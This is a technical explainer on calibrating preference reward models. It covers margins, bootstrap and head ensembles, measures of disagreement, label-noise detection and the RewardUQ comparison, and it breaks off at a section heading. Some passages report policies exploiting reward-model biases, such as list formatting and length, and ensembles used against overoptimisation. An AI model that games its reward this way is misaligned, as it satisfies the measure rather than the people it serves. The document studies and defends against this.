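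The target margin given by the formula also depends on the language model's other responses. If the model produces few responses of intermediate quality, the two responses being compared might be at the 90th and 85th percentiles instead of the 90th and 60th. With four responses per prompt, the target margin then drops from 1.22 to 0.17. For mathematics, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a language model that writes many nearly correct solutions, since these fall between plausible wrong answers and correct ones and so widen the margin between the two, where it is most useful.

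A larger $N$ can lower accuracy because training pairs increasingly contrast an excellent response with an ordinary one, and comparisons between two similar responses of middling quality become rare. In an artificial task with 131,072 training pairs, models trained with $N = 2$ were up to 10 points more accurate than models trained with $N = 8$. The smaller $N$ showed no such advantage on real prompts from UltraFeedback, so the harm may be small in ordinary use. Still, a reward model trained with a large $N$ can produce very large margins even though its training data included few subtle pairs.

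### Subtle pairs at large margins

Most subtle pairs should have small margins. Small margins are appropriate for contested pairs and for hard pairs whose deciding difference the model can't detect. To check this, the developer counts how many pairs marked in advance as subtle fall in each margin bin.

Some errors at small margins are unavoidable with limited data. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin, so an error large enough to reverse a close pair may not reverse a clear one. They tested this with 16 artificial items by spacing the true scores evenly, which kept the ranking but widened the smallest margins. Models then learned the ranking from fewer comparisons, and improved most on the pairs that had been closest together.

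The margin may also predict accuracy less well on tasks where one small mistake makes an answer worthless. *Calibrated Preference Learning* suggests this as a possible reason for differences between the categories of RewardBench 2. Responses in Focus and Safety can be better or worse by degrees, and the model's confidence can vary with the difference in quality. In mathematics and precise instruction following, a nearly perfect response may be wrong. The two functions that differ by an off-by-one error are another example.

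Subtle pairs with large margins are the ones to read by hand, because the overall curve can easily hide them. Suppose the bin with the largest margins holds 280 clear pairs with an accuracy of 98% and 20 subtle pairs with an accuracy of 50%. The bin's overall accuracy is about 95%, which looks good, even though the model does no better than chance on the subtle pairs while being almost certain of its choices.

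A manual review should include pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. A large margin on such a pair may come from the decisive error in the worse response, or from a heading or extra sentence that happened to be in the better one. Rescoring the pair after making the same edit to both responses, or after moving the heading from one to the other, helps show which feature produced the margin.

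When a reward model disagrees with a test label, the error may be in the label or in the model. If a model is calibrated on correct labels and 10% of the test labels are flipped, about 94% of its apparent errors at a margin of 5 are flipped labels, compared with 23% at a margin of 1. The share is lower for an overconfident model, and the only way to measure it is to carefully judge each pair a second time.

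## Training a bootstrap ensemble and measuring disagreement

The checks so far use a single reward model, so they can't show whether a large margin depends on a few training pairs that could easily have been different. A bootstrap ensemble tests this with several reward models, called members, each trained on a different random resample of the same preference data. Their disagreement on a pair is the spread of their margins or preference probabilities. Developers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data could reduce.

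### Resampling the training data

To train one member of the ensemble, a developer draws prompts at random from the training data, with replacement, until the sample has as many prompts as the original data. Each draw includes all of the prompt's pairs, so a prompt drawn three times counts three times in the loss. The developer then trains a reward model on this sample with its own random seed, which sets the final layer's starting values and the order of the training pairs. After training all the members, the developer scores the same test pairs with each of them, which gives every test pair one signed margin per member.

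Each resample contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. If there are $n$ prompts, one draw misses a particular prompt with probability $1 - 1/n$, and all $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37.$$

About 37% of prompts appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often. Any two members have only about 40% of the prompts in common.

Resampling individual pairs produces too little variety when prompts repeat. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 prompts with ten pairs each. A resample of 10,000 individual pairs will almost always include all 1,000 prompts, because the chance of missing any given prompt is about 1 in 22,000. The ensemble members would then be trained on the same prompts, and their disagreement would understate how much the scores depend on which prompts were in the data. When one conversation yields a pair at every turn,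 as in Bai and colleagues' data, the developer should resample whole conversations.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use a simpler variant. For each member, every pair gets a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so a member trains on about half of the pairs, each counted twice. These weights have an average of 1 and a variance of 1, nearly the same as the number of times a pair appears in an ordinary bootstrap resample. The developer can draw a weight when a pair first comes up in training, so the variant doesn't need a list of the full dataset. Gleave and Irving drew the weights during the first pass through the data and reused them in later passes. With new weights in every pass, each member would eventually see nearly all the pairs, and the members would lose much of their variety. If prompts repeat, all the pairs of one prompt should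 get the same weight.

Either method gives each member less information than the full dataset contains. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) avoided resampling for this reason in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and trained all five members on all the data. A developer who only wants to measure disagreement can instead train one more model on the full data and use its scores for everything else. The disagreement then comes from models slightly weaker than the one in use.

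### Training resamples and test resamples

A bootstrap ensemble gives a spread for every test pair, whereas the bootstrap for error bars, which resamples the test set, gives a range for a single number, such as the accuracy on code.

A developer can put an error bar on the average disagreement in a category by resampling the test prompts while keeping the ensemble members fixed. This error bar reflects uncertainty from the choice of test prompts but not from the small number of members, and a larger test set doesn't make up for having only five members.

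### What differs between members

Members can differ in more than their data, and many published ensembles don't resample at all. Coste and colleagues' members differ only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training pairs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) refers to a bootstrap ensemble but describes three members with different seeds, final layers and mini-batches, the small groups of examples that training processes together. That sounds like a change in order rather than a resample, so it helps to check whether a paper that uses the term resampled its data.

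A developer can find out how much disagreement comes from the data by training a second ensemble on the full dataset with only the seeds changed. If the margins have an average variance of 1.0 with resampling and 0.7 without it, resampling accounts for roughly 0.3. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles both ways and found no significant difference in how well disagreement tracked error.

Pretraining is a larger source of variety. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and members that start from the same one share its way of representing language. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. On held-out preference pairs for summaries and for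 helpfulness, the accuracies of these 25 had a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often.

Pretraining five large models is too expensive for most developers. Even training five full reward models from one pretrained model takes five times the computation and storage of one reward model, so the members of some ensembles share most of the network.

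Ensembles need the least compute and memory when their members share everything except the final layer, called the head. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) first trained a reward model with two billion parameters and one head. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models, and a single pass through the network produces all ten scores.

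The Bradley-Terry loss for a linear head on a frozen network usually has a single minimum, so heads trained for long enough on identical data end up with nearly the same weights, wherever they started. Their disagreement then depends largely on how early the developer stops training. Resampling the data for each head helps because it gives each head's loss a different minimum.

Heads with hidden layers can end up with different solutions even when trained on identical data. *RewardUQ* trains 20 such heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and adds a penalty for moving far from the random starting weights, which keeps the heads different. The amount of disagreement then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses.

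Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ throughout the network. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, together called an adapter. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. This saves storage, but every adapter changes the network's internal calculations, so each member needs its own pass through the network. *RewardUQ* uses eight adapters and limits them to models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required, but it tests heads on models of up to 32 billion.

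| Kind of ensemble | Networks to store | Passes to score a response | Members used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained models | One per member | One per member | 5 (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Full models from one pretrained model | One per member | One per member | 3 to 42 (Gleave and Irving), 5 (Coste and colleagues) |
| LoRA adapters | One, plus small adapters | One per member | 8 (*RewardUQ*) |
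| Heads with hidden layers | One | One | 20 (*RewardUQ*) |
| Linear heads | One | One | 10 (Banerjee and Gopalan) |

A shared network can be trained along with its heads instead of being frozen. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained three linear heads and their shared network together, and compared this ensemble with three separate models. Policies trained with either ensemble scored similarly under a larger reward model. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, while the separate models had three. But the policies were trained on the lowest of the three scores, so their similar results don't establish that the two ensembles disagreed on the same responses.

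### How many members

Most ensembles have only three to ten members, mainly because larger ones need more compute and memory. Zhou and Biyik used five because it is the common choice, and larger ensembles ran out of GPU memory even with the small networks in their control tasks. Ahmed and colleagues chose three because, they say, earlier work had found no gain from four or five. Those studies judged an ensemble by the policy it produced, but measuring disagreement on individual pairs takes more members.

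The next table shows how precisely ensembles of different sizes estimate the standard deviation of the margins on one pair. It assumes that the members' margins follow a bell curve and that their measured standard deviation is 1. The second column gives the 95% range for the standard deviation of an unlimited number of members.

| Members | Plausible standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
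| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 42 | 0.82 to 1.3 |

Five members are enough to distinguish a pair with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one with a standard deviation of 2, but not to reliably rank pairs whose disagreement differs by half. Averaging over a category reduces this noise only partly, because the same five members score every pair. If one training run goes wrong, disagreement rises everywhere, so a developer should check each member's accuracy before looking at the spread.

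### Centring the scores

Disagreement between raw scores can be meaningless. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its Bradley-Terry loss, so different members may learn different constants. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10. Both margins are 1, so the members agree exactly about the pair, but the first response's raw scores, 1 and 11, have a standard deviation of 7.1.

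The constant cancels out in a margin, so a developer who only compares pairs can skip this step. The step matters when measuring the uncertainty of a single response, for example to penalise uncertain responses during policy training. It also matters when taking the lowest or median score across members, because a member with a low enough constant would always give the lowest score.

Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair,

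$$\eta\,\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) + r(x,\text{rejected})\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5, without favouring any particular margin strongly. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that developers often overlook this step. The penalty only acts on training prompts, so the constants may still differ on new ones. After training, a developer can remove them by scoring a few reference responses to each prompt and subtracting every member's average on those responses from its other scores. Reward models trained to predict ratings, like those of Lou and colleagues, don't have this freedom, because the rating scale fixes the constant.

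Banerjee and Gopalan measured how much both raw scores and margins varied across their ten heads. On the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, the raw scores had a median variance above 3 in each part. Heads that differed only by a constant could produce this variance, but the variance of their margins would be zero. Banerjee and Gopalan plotted the margin variance and found that it was not zero, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

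Even after centring, the uncertainty of two separate scores can differ from the uncertainty of their margin. *RewardUQ* gives each response a range of plausible scores, typically two standard deviations either side of the average, and takes the largest and smallest margins that the ranges allow. If two responses score $3 \pm 2$ and $1 \pm 2$, the margin could lie anywhere from −2 to 6. But when two responses are similar, a member that scores one too high often scores the other too high as well. If every member's margin is 2, the members don't disagree about the pair at all. For subtle pairs, the developer should therefore compute each member's margin first, then the spread of those margins.

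### Measures of disagreement

Let $m_k$ be the signed margin of member $k$ on a pair, $p_k = \sigma(m_k)$ its preference probability, and $K$ the number of members. The standard deviation of the margins is

$$s_m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k-\bar m)^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin. Replacing the margins with probabilities gives the standard deviation of the probabilities, whose square is the measure Gleave and Irving use. A vote split counts how many members rank each response higher. Lou and colleagues take the largest gap between any two members' scores, but this gap tends to grow as members are added, so it isn't comparable between ensembles of different sizes.

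Mutual information measures how much knowing which member is right would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Writing $\bar p$ for the average probability,

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 if all members give the same probability, whatever that is, and 1 bit if half are certain that one response is better and half are certain that the other is.

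Suppose five members give one pair preference probabilities of 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, and another pair 0.95, 0.10, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50. Both average 0.51, so a developer who saw only the averages would treat the pairs alike. But every member rates the responses in the near-even pair as about equally likely to win, while in the conflicting pair some members strongly favor $A$ and others strongly favor $B$. The table adds a third pair, for which the members give margins of 3, 5, 7, 4 and 6.

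| | Near-even pair | Conflicting pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.016 | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0.06 | 2.08 | 1.58 |
| Votes for $A$, for $B$ and tied | 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.013 |

The vote splits on both the first two pairs because it counts a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.95. If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, the variance of the votes is 0.20 for the near-even pair and 0.25 for the conflicting one. The other measures differ by a factor of more than 20 between the two pairs. Adding 0.05 to every margin would make the vote on the near-even pair unanimous, while the conflicting pair would need an increase of about 2.2.

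A developer who looks for uncertain pairs by vote split will therefore find many pairs with small margins, which a single reward model could have found. Zhou and Biyik's control experiments are consistent with this. They tested three rules for choosing which pairs to label next, each with five methods of estimating uncertainty. Choosing by mutual information did at least as well as random choice with all five methods, but choosing by the variance of the predicted labels, which amounts to a vote split, did not.

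For the clear pair, the standard deviation of the margins is large but that of the preference probabilities is close to zero, because the logistic function is nearly flat at large margins. The standard deviation of the probabilities is better for deciding which rankings to trust, but that of the margins is more relevant to policy training, where a response that scores 7 points above another receives a much larger reward than one that scores 3 points above it.

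Both also depend on the scale of the scores. If every member's margins were ten times larger, the standard deviation of the probabilities on the near-even pair would rise from 0.016 to 0.15, although each member would still prefer the same response in every pair. Overconfident members can therefore appear to disagree more than they should. Fitting a temperature for the members on labelled pairs before measuring disagreement in probabilities reduces this effect.

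### Averaging probabilities or margins

An ensemble can also produce a single prediction, by averaging either its members' probabilities or their margins. For the conflicting pair, the average probability is 0.51, while the average margin of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 0.54. The gap is often wider when the members favour the same response. For example, two members with margins of 1 and 5 have an average margin of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, but their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86.

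The difference comes from the flattening of the logistic function. Going from a margin of 3 to 5 adds 4 percentage points to the probability, but going from 3 to 1 removes 22. If the margins are spread around $\bar m$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $s_m$, a standard approximation for the average probability is

$$\bar p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s_m^2/8}}\right).$$

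Averaging probabilities therefore works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each pair instead of one for all pairs. The temperature is 1 where the members agree and about 1.6 where their margins have a standard deviation of 2, so averaging lowers confidence most where the members disagree.

The average margin and the average probability can favour different responses. If three members give margins of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the average margin gives $A$ a probability of 0.58, but the average of the members' probabilities for $A$ is only 0.45. If a policy is trained on the members' average score, the developer should draw the calibration curve from the average margin, because a curve drawn from average probabilities would describe different predictions from the ones the policy learns from.

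## What ensemble disagreement does and does not indicate

Disagreement in a bootstrap ensemble measures how much a prediction depends on which preference data the developer collected. Each resample stands in for another dataset that the same annotators could have produced from the same kinds of prompts. If the members' margins on a pair differ widely, another such dataset could easily have led to a different margin. Similar margins indicate that most such datasets would have led to about the same margin, but that margin may still be wrong.

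### Sampling variation and shared error

Write $m^*$ for the signed margin that matches people's choices on a pair, $m$ for the margin of a reward model trained on one random dataset, and $\mu$ for the average of $m$ over all the datasets the developer could have collected. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m-m^*)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}[m] + (\mu-m^*)^2.$$

The variance of the members' margins estimates the first term. The second term is the error shared by all models trained in the same way, and resampling can't reveal it because every resample comes from the same dataset. Suppose people prefer $B$, with a true margin of $m^* = -1$, and five members give margins of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 in favour of $A$. The variance is 0.005, while the squared shared error is $(2 - (-1))^2 = 9$.

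More data of the same kind reduces only the variance. Four times as many pairs would roughly halve the standard deviation of the margins but leave the shared error unchanged. In the earlier example of users who want to sort a list in Python, every member trained on unlimited data would give the same wrong probabilities, so disagreement would be zero.

Ensemble disagreement captures only part of epistemic uncertainty, because the members usually share the same pretrained model, group of annotators and loss. Changing any of these could also change the prediction.

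Random seeds add to the disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) concludes that disagreement among ten heads trained on the same data reflects meaningful differences in learned preferences. But only comparing these differences with the heads' errors could show that they help identify wrong rankings.

### Four combinations

The average probability and the disagreement are more informative together than separately. In the table, all the probabilities are for response $A$.

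| Average | Members' probabilities | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | People are split | All members miss the deciding difference |
| Near 0.5 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 | The data hardly cover this kind of pair | Members differ because of their seeds |
| Far from 0.5 | 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | The data consistently favour $A$ | All members share an error |
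| Far from 0.5 | 0.34, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | The ranking depends on a few training examples | One training run went wrong |

The first row can indicate either a contested pair or a hard one, though developers often assume the pair is contested and that more labels would waste money. Suppose two functions are identical except for an off-by-one error in one of them. If no ensemble member detects the error, all of them will give a probability near 0.5 and agree closely. Careful judges would still all choose the correct function, and training on pairs with similar errors might teach the model to do so too.

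Disagreement also tends to be small on subtle pairs for a purely mathematical reason. If the members are linear heads on a shared network, the margin of member $k$ is

$$m_k = w_k \cdot (z_A - z_B),$$

where $w_k$ is the head's list of weights and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the network's internal representations of the two responses. If the difference between the representations shrinks to a tenth, so do all the margins and their standard deviation. Two nearly identical functions will therefore usually produce little disagreement, whatever the training data contained.

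Dividing the average margin by the standard deviation removes this effect. A pair with an average margin of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same ratio, 0.4, as one with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. The ensemble's preference is equally uncertain for both pairs, although the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100.

More labels are most likely to help in the case described in the second row. If the disagreement comes from the data, it should fall after the developer adds similar pairs and retrains the ensemble. If people are split on which response is better, the members' probabilities will converge near 0.5.

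The last row is a reason to check the member that gave a probability of 0.34. The developer knows which prompts were missing from its resample, but with five members, far too many prompts will be candidates to identify the ones responsible for the disagreement. If the same member disagrees with the others on most pairs, its training probably went wrong.

The third row is the easiest to misread, because agreement among five ensemble members is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict was correct would be 1,024 to 1. If they always made the same errors, the odds would be 4 to 1, the same as for one judge. Bootstrap members share more errors than independent judges would, because they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same annotators.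 If those annotators overlooked a certain kind of factual error, all the members will have learned to overlook it too.

### Disagreement compared with known error

Testing whether disagreement predicts error requires knowing the true preference probabilities, which single human labels don't provide. In 2022, Gleave and Irving built an artificial annotator, or oracle, to supply them. They trained a reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew new labels from those probabilities, so that a summary with a 0.7 probability of being preferred won 70% of the time, and trained ensembles on a subset of the relabeled pairs.

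They measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the ensemble's probability instead of the true one. If the true probability is 0.7, the divergence is 0.08 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.15 for a prediction of 0.9. They then ranked the test pairs by error and by the variance of the members' probabilities, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

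The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. At a correlation of 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. Part of the increase in correlation probably comes from measuring the same spread more precisely, since three members give a very rough estimate of it.

The average correlation was slightly higher with bootstrapping than without, but the error bars overlapped for language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The number of ensemble members mattered more than whether they trained on different data.

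Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation well below 1 with the size of the error, because an uncertain prediction can have a small error by chance. Suppose the error in each pair's margin is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the disagreement. If about two-thirds of pairs have a disagreement within a factor of 1.65 of the median, the rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the error is only about 0.4. With a factor of 2.7, it is about 0.7. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore weak, but how far it falls short of a perfect measure's depends on how much the true uncertainty varied between pairs.

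The test was also easier in one respect because the oracle that supplied the labels was itself a reward model, so another reward model could in principle learn its probabilities exactly. Any mistakes the oracle had learned from its human annotators counted as correct. If human preferences were the standard, errors shared by all the ensemble members would also count, and disagreement can't detect those.

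Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model. They suggested training several language models from scratch and speculated that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. Their results cover one narrow task and models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the 0.36 figure may not hold for current reward models.

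### Accuracy by level of disagreement

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained five preference models, which predict a probability for a pair of responses, on about 90,000 pairs relabelled by an artificial oracle. It then sorted held-out pairs into ten equal groups by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the group with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the group with the most.

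Checking only the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement would miss most of the errors. The error rate was 40.6% in that group and 24.3% overall, so the group contained about 17% of all errors. The tenth with the least disagreement had an error rate of 8%. If five models were each right 76% of the time and erred independently, only about 0.3% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, so shared errors were probably common even in the low-disagreement group.

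The steady fall in accuracy doesn't establish that the ensemble adds anything to a single model's confidence. The standard deviation of the members' probabilities is roughly

$$s_p \approx \bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,s_m,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the margins. If $s_m$ is 0.5 for every pair, $s_p$ is 0.125 when the average probability is 0.5 but only 0.024 when it is 0.95. Sorting pairs by the variance of their probabilities therefore partly sorts them by how close they are to 0.5, where any reasonable model makes more errors.

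To check whether disagreement adds information beyond confidence, a developer can take pairs with similar average confidence, such as those between 0.7 and 0.8, and split them into halves with low and high disagreement. If accuracy is 80% in the low-disagreement half and 70% in the other, disagreement does add information. If accuracy is 75% in both, it adds none, and the developer could have skipped training the ensemble.

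This result doesn't conflict with Gleave and Irving's, because the two tests define error differently. On an evenly matched pair, a prediction of 0.5 has no error when compared with the true probability, but is wrong half the time when compared with a single label.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If disagreement identifies gaps in the data, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should improve a reward model faster than labelling random pairs. Gleave and Irving tested this approach, called active learning, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, their program drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random and revealed the human label of the pair it rated most informative, up to 4,096 labels.

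None of the three methods tested for choosing the pair was significantly better than choosing pairs at random. One took the pair with a probability closest to 0.5, and another took the pair with the highest variance among the ensemble members. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the pair with the highest reward according to that member.

One possible explanation for the failure is that the disagreement measured uncertainty poorly, as the oracle test suggests. Another is that most pairs were about equally informative, so no selection rule could have helped much. Choosing pairs with probabilities near 0.5 has the further weakness of favouring contested pairs, whose labels are close to random. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated throughout, but that didn't make them useful for choosing data.

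*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a better result for process reward models, which judge the individual steps of a solution. The method combines the spread of an ensemble's predictions with the uncertainty of the prediction itself, and the two were complementary. One reason may be that a step in a calculation is usually either correct or not, so a prediction near 0.5 is more likely to indicate something the model could learn than it is on matters of taste, where it may only mean that people differ.

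### Far from the training data

Ensemble disagreement may be less reliable on unfamiliar text, where it is supposed to be most useful. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on five world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. The models differed only in their random seed. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those in the training data, but 0.03 when the actions were random. Disagreement ranked errors better when combined with a measure of how similar each case was to the training data. World models differ a great deal from reward models, so these results are only weak evidence of what might happen with preferences.

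In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found both useful disagreement and shared errors in reward models. When they used one reward model to pick the best of several new responses, models from other pretraining runs scored that response much lower than the first model did, despite having similar accuracy on held-out pairs. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the response higher scores than those from other runs, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors.

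More varied ensembles also chose better responses. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs of the same language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and 90% for ensembles of five from different pretraining runs. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

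Even separately pretrained members made some of the same mistakes. Training a chatbot with the ensemble raised the share of answers in list format to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, but shorter and with fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Training with each member alone led to similar changes, so averaging over members couldn't prevent them.

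Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how models extrapolate. Suppose the members have learned that each extra word adds about 0.01 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between members. If one response is 50 words longer, the margin from length is 0.5, give or take 0.05. If it is 1,000 words longer, the margin is 10, give or take 1. Every member then gives the longer response a probability close to 1 of being better, and these probabilities differ by less than 0.001, although the data may contain nothing to support such a large effect.

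### Wrong and ambiguous labels

An ensemble can also help find bad labels in its own training data, although the average margin is more useful for this than the disagreement. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data, each in a different random order, so this wasn't a bootstrap ensemble. For each pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten signed margins (the labelled winner's score minus the loser's).

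The mean was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average still preferred the response labelled as worse, even after training on that label. To check the labels on held-out pairs, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54% where the mean was near zero, and 96% among the 500 pairs with the highest means.

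They also divided the training data into ten groups by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest means did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing those groups' labels improved the results. The models trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate.

The low-mean groups therefore contained many labels that were wrong by GPT-4's standard. But GPT-4 may share the reward models' bias toward long or polished answers, so a label that conflicts with both may come from an annotator who noticed a mistake that neither detected.

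The standard deviation was less helpful. It was lowest for pairs with means in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. Three of Wang and colleagues' examples show this pattern. The last column is an estimate that assumes the margins follow a bell curve.

| Prompt | Their description | Mean margin | Standard deviation of margins | Standard deviation of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
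| How to study for a test | Incorrect label | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Planning a running routine | Ambiguous | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| A singer's home address | Strong preference | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

In the ambiguous pair, both responses ask the user what kind of running or programme they want. This pair has the least disagreement of the three when measured by the margins, but by far the most when measured by the probabilities.

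Differences in scale may explain much of the spread in the other two pairs. If the models' scores differ in scale by about 12%, a mean margin of 9 will have a standard deviation of about 1.1 even if every model ranks the responses the same way. For these two pairs, the standard deviations are 11% and 13% of the mean margins. A developer who used the spread of the margins to search for ambiguous pairs would find the pair about the singer's address before the one about the running routine.

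Finding bad labels this way is partly circular, because the bad labels also influence the models used to find them. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested this by reversing 40% of the training labels. A reward model that selected its own training pairs by keeping those with low loss scored 67.6% accuracy on RewardBench, the lowest of the versions they compared, because it tended to keep pairs that fit its existing errors. Accuracy was higher when two models selected pairs for each other.

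Each bootstrap resample leaves out some of the prompts, so the developer can check each label using only the ensemble members that never trained on it. Those members cannot have memorised the label, but they may still have learned the same error from similar pairs.

### Confident errors in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four methods of measuring uncertainty under the same conditions and tests whether their measures separate right rankings from wrong ones. None of the methods resamples the data. Two are the ensembles described above, one of small heads and one of LoRA adapters. The third scores each response 20 times, using dropout to randomly switch off different parts of the final internal representation each time. The fourth trains a single linear head and uses a formula to calculate how precisely the training data determine its weights.

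As before, a ranking counts as confident if the two responses' ranges of plausible scores don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that a model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate is the share it ranks wrongly and confidently. With $a$ for the accuracy, *RewardUQ* combines them into the score

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

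Here are two made-up methods, both of which rank 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly:

| Method | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident rankings that are wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ranges | 700 | 120 | 14.6% | 0.50 |
| Wider ranges | 500 | 50 | 9.1% | 0.46 |

The method with narrower ranges has the higher score, although more of its confident rankings are wrong. A developer who wants to avoid confident errors might prefer the other method, so the two rates are worth reporting separately. Both rates also depend on how wide the ranges are set. *RewardUQ* extends the ranges two standard deviations either side of the average for the head ensemble and dropout, but half a standard deviation for the single linear head.

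The comparison covers general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models built from the same family. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. The single linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model gave higher accuracy and more confident correct rankings than starting from a general-purpose model. The gain was largest for the two methods that keep the network frozen, since they rely entirely on its existing representations. With a general-purpose starting model, LoRA adapters and dropout did better because they adjust the whole network.

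This advice has a drawback when the aim is to measure disagreement. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, while the new training sets had between 62,000 and 273,000. All members of an ensemble share the effects of that earlier training, and resampling the smaller dataset doesn't vary those effects. The members may therefore agree because of errors in data that the developer never sees.

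Larger models were more accurate but also more overconfident, which offset part of the improvement. As models grew, their confident-false rate fell more slowly than their confident-true rate rose.

*RewardUQ* also checks whether the ranges are calibrated. The ranges of two scores imply lower and upper limits for the preference probability. If the average lower limit in a bin is 0.60 but people chose the response only 55% of the time, the error for that bin is 0.05, whereas it would be zero if they had chosen it 70% of the time. The average error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the largest general-purpose model.

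Wide ranges make it easy to achieve a low error of this kind. A method that gave every pair a range from 0 to 1 would have no error, but it would not rank any pair confidently. The researchers also chose each method's settings partly by requiring a low error on validation data, which makes the low values less surprising.

### Ensembles that vote like annotators

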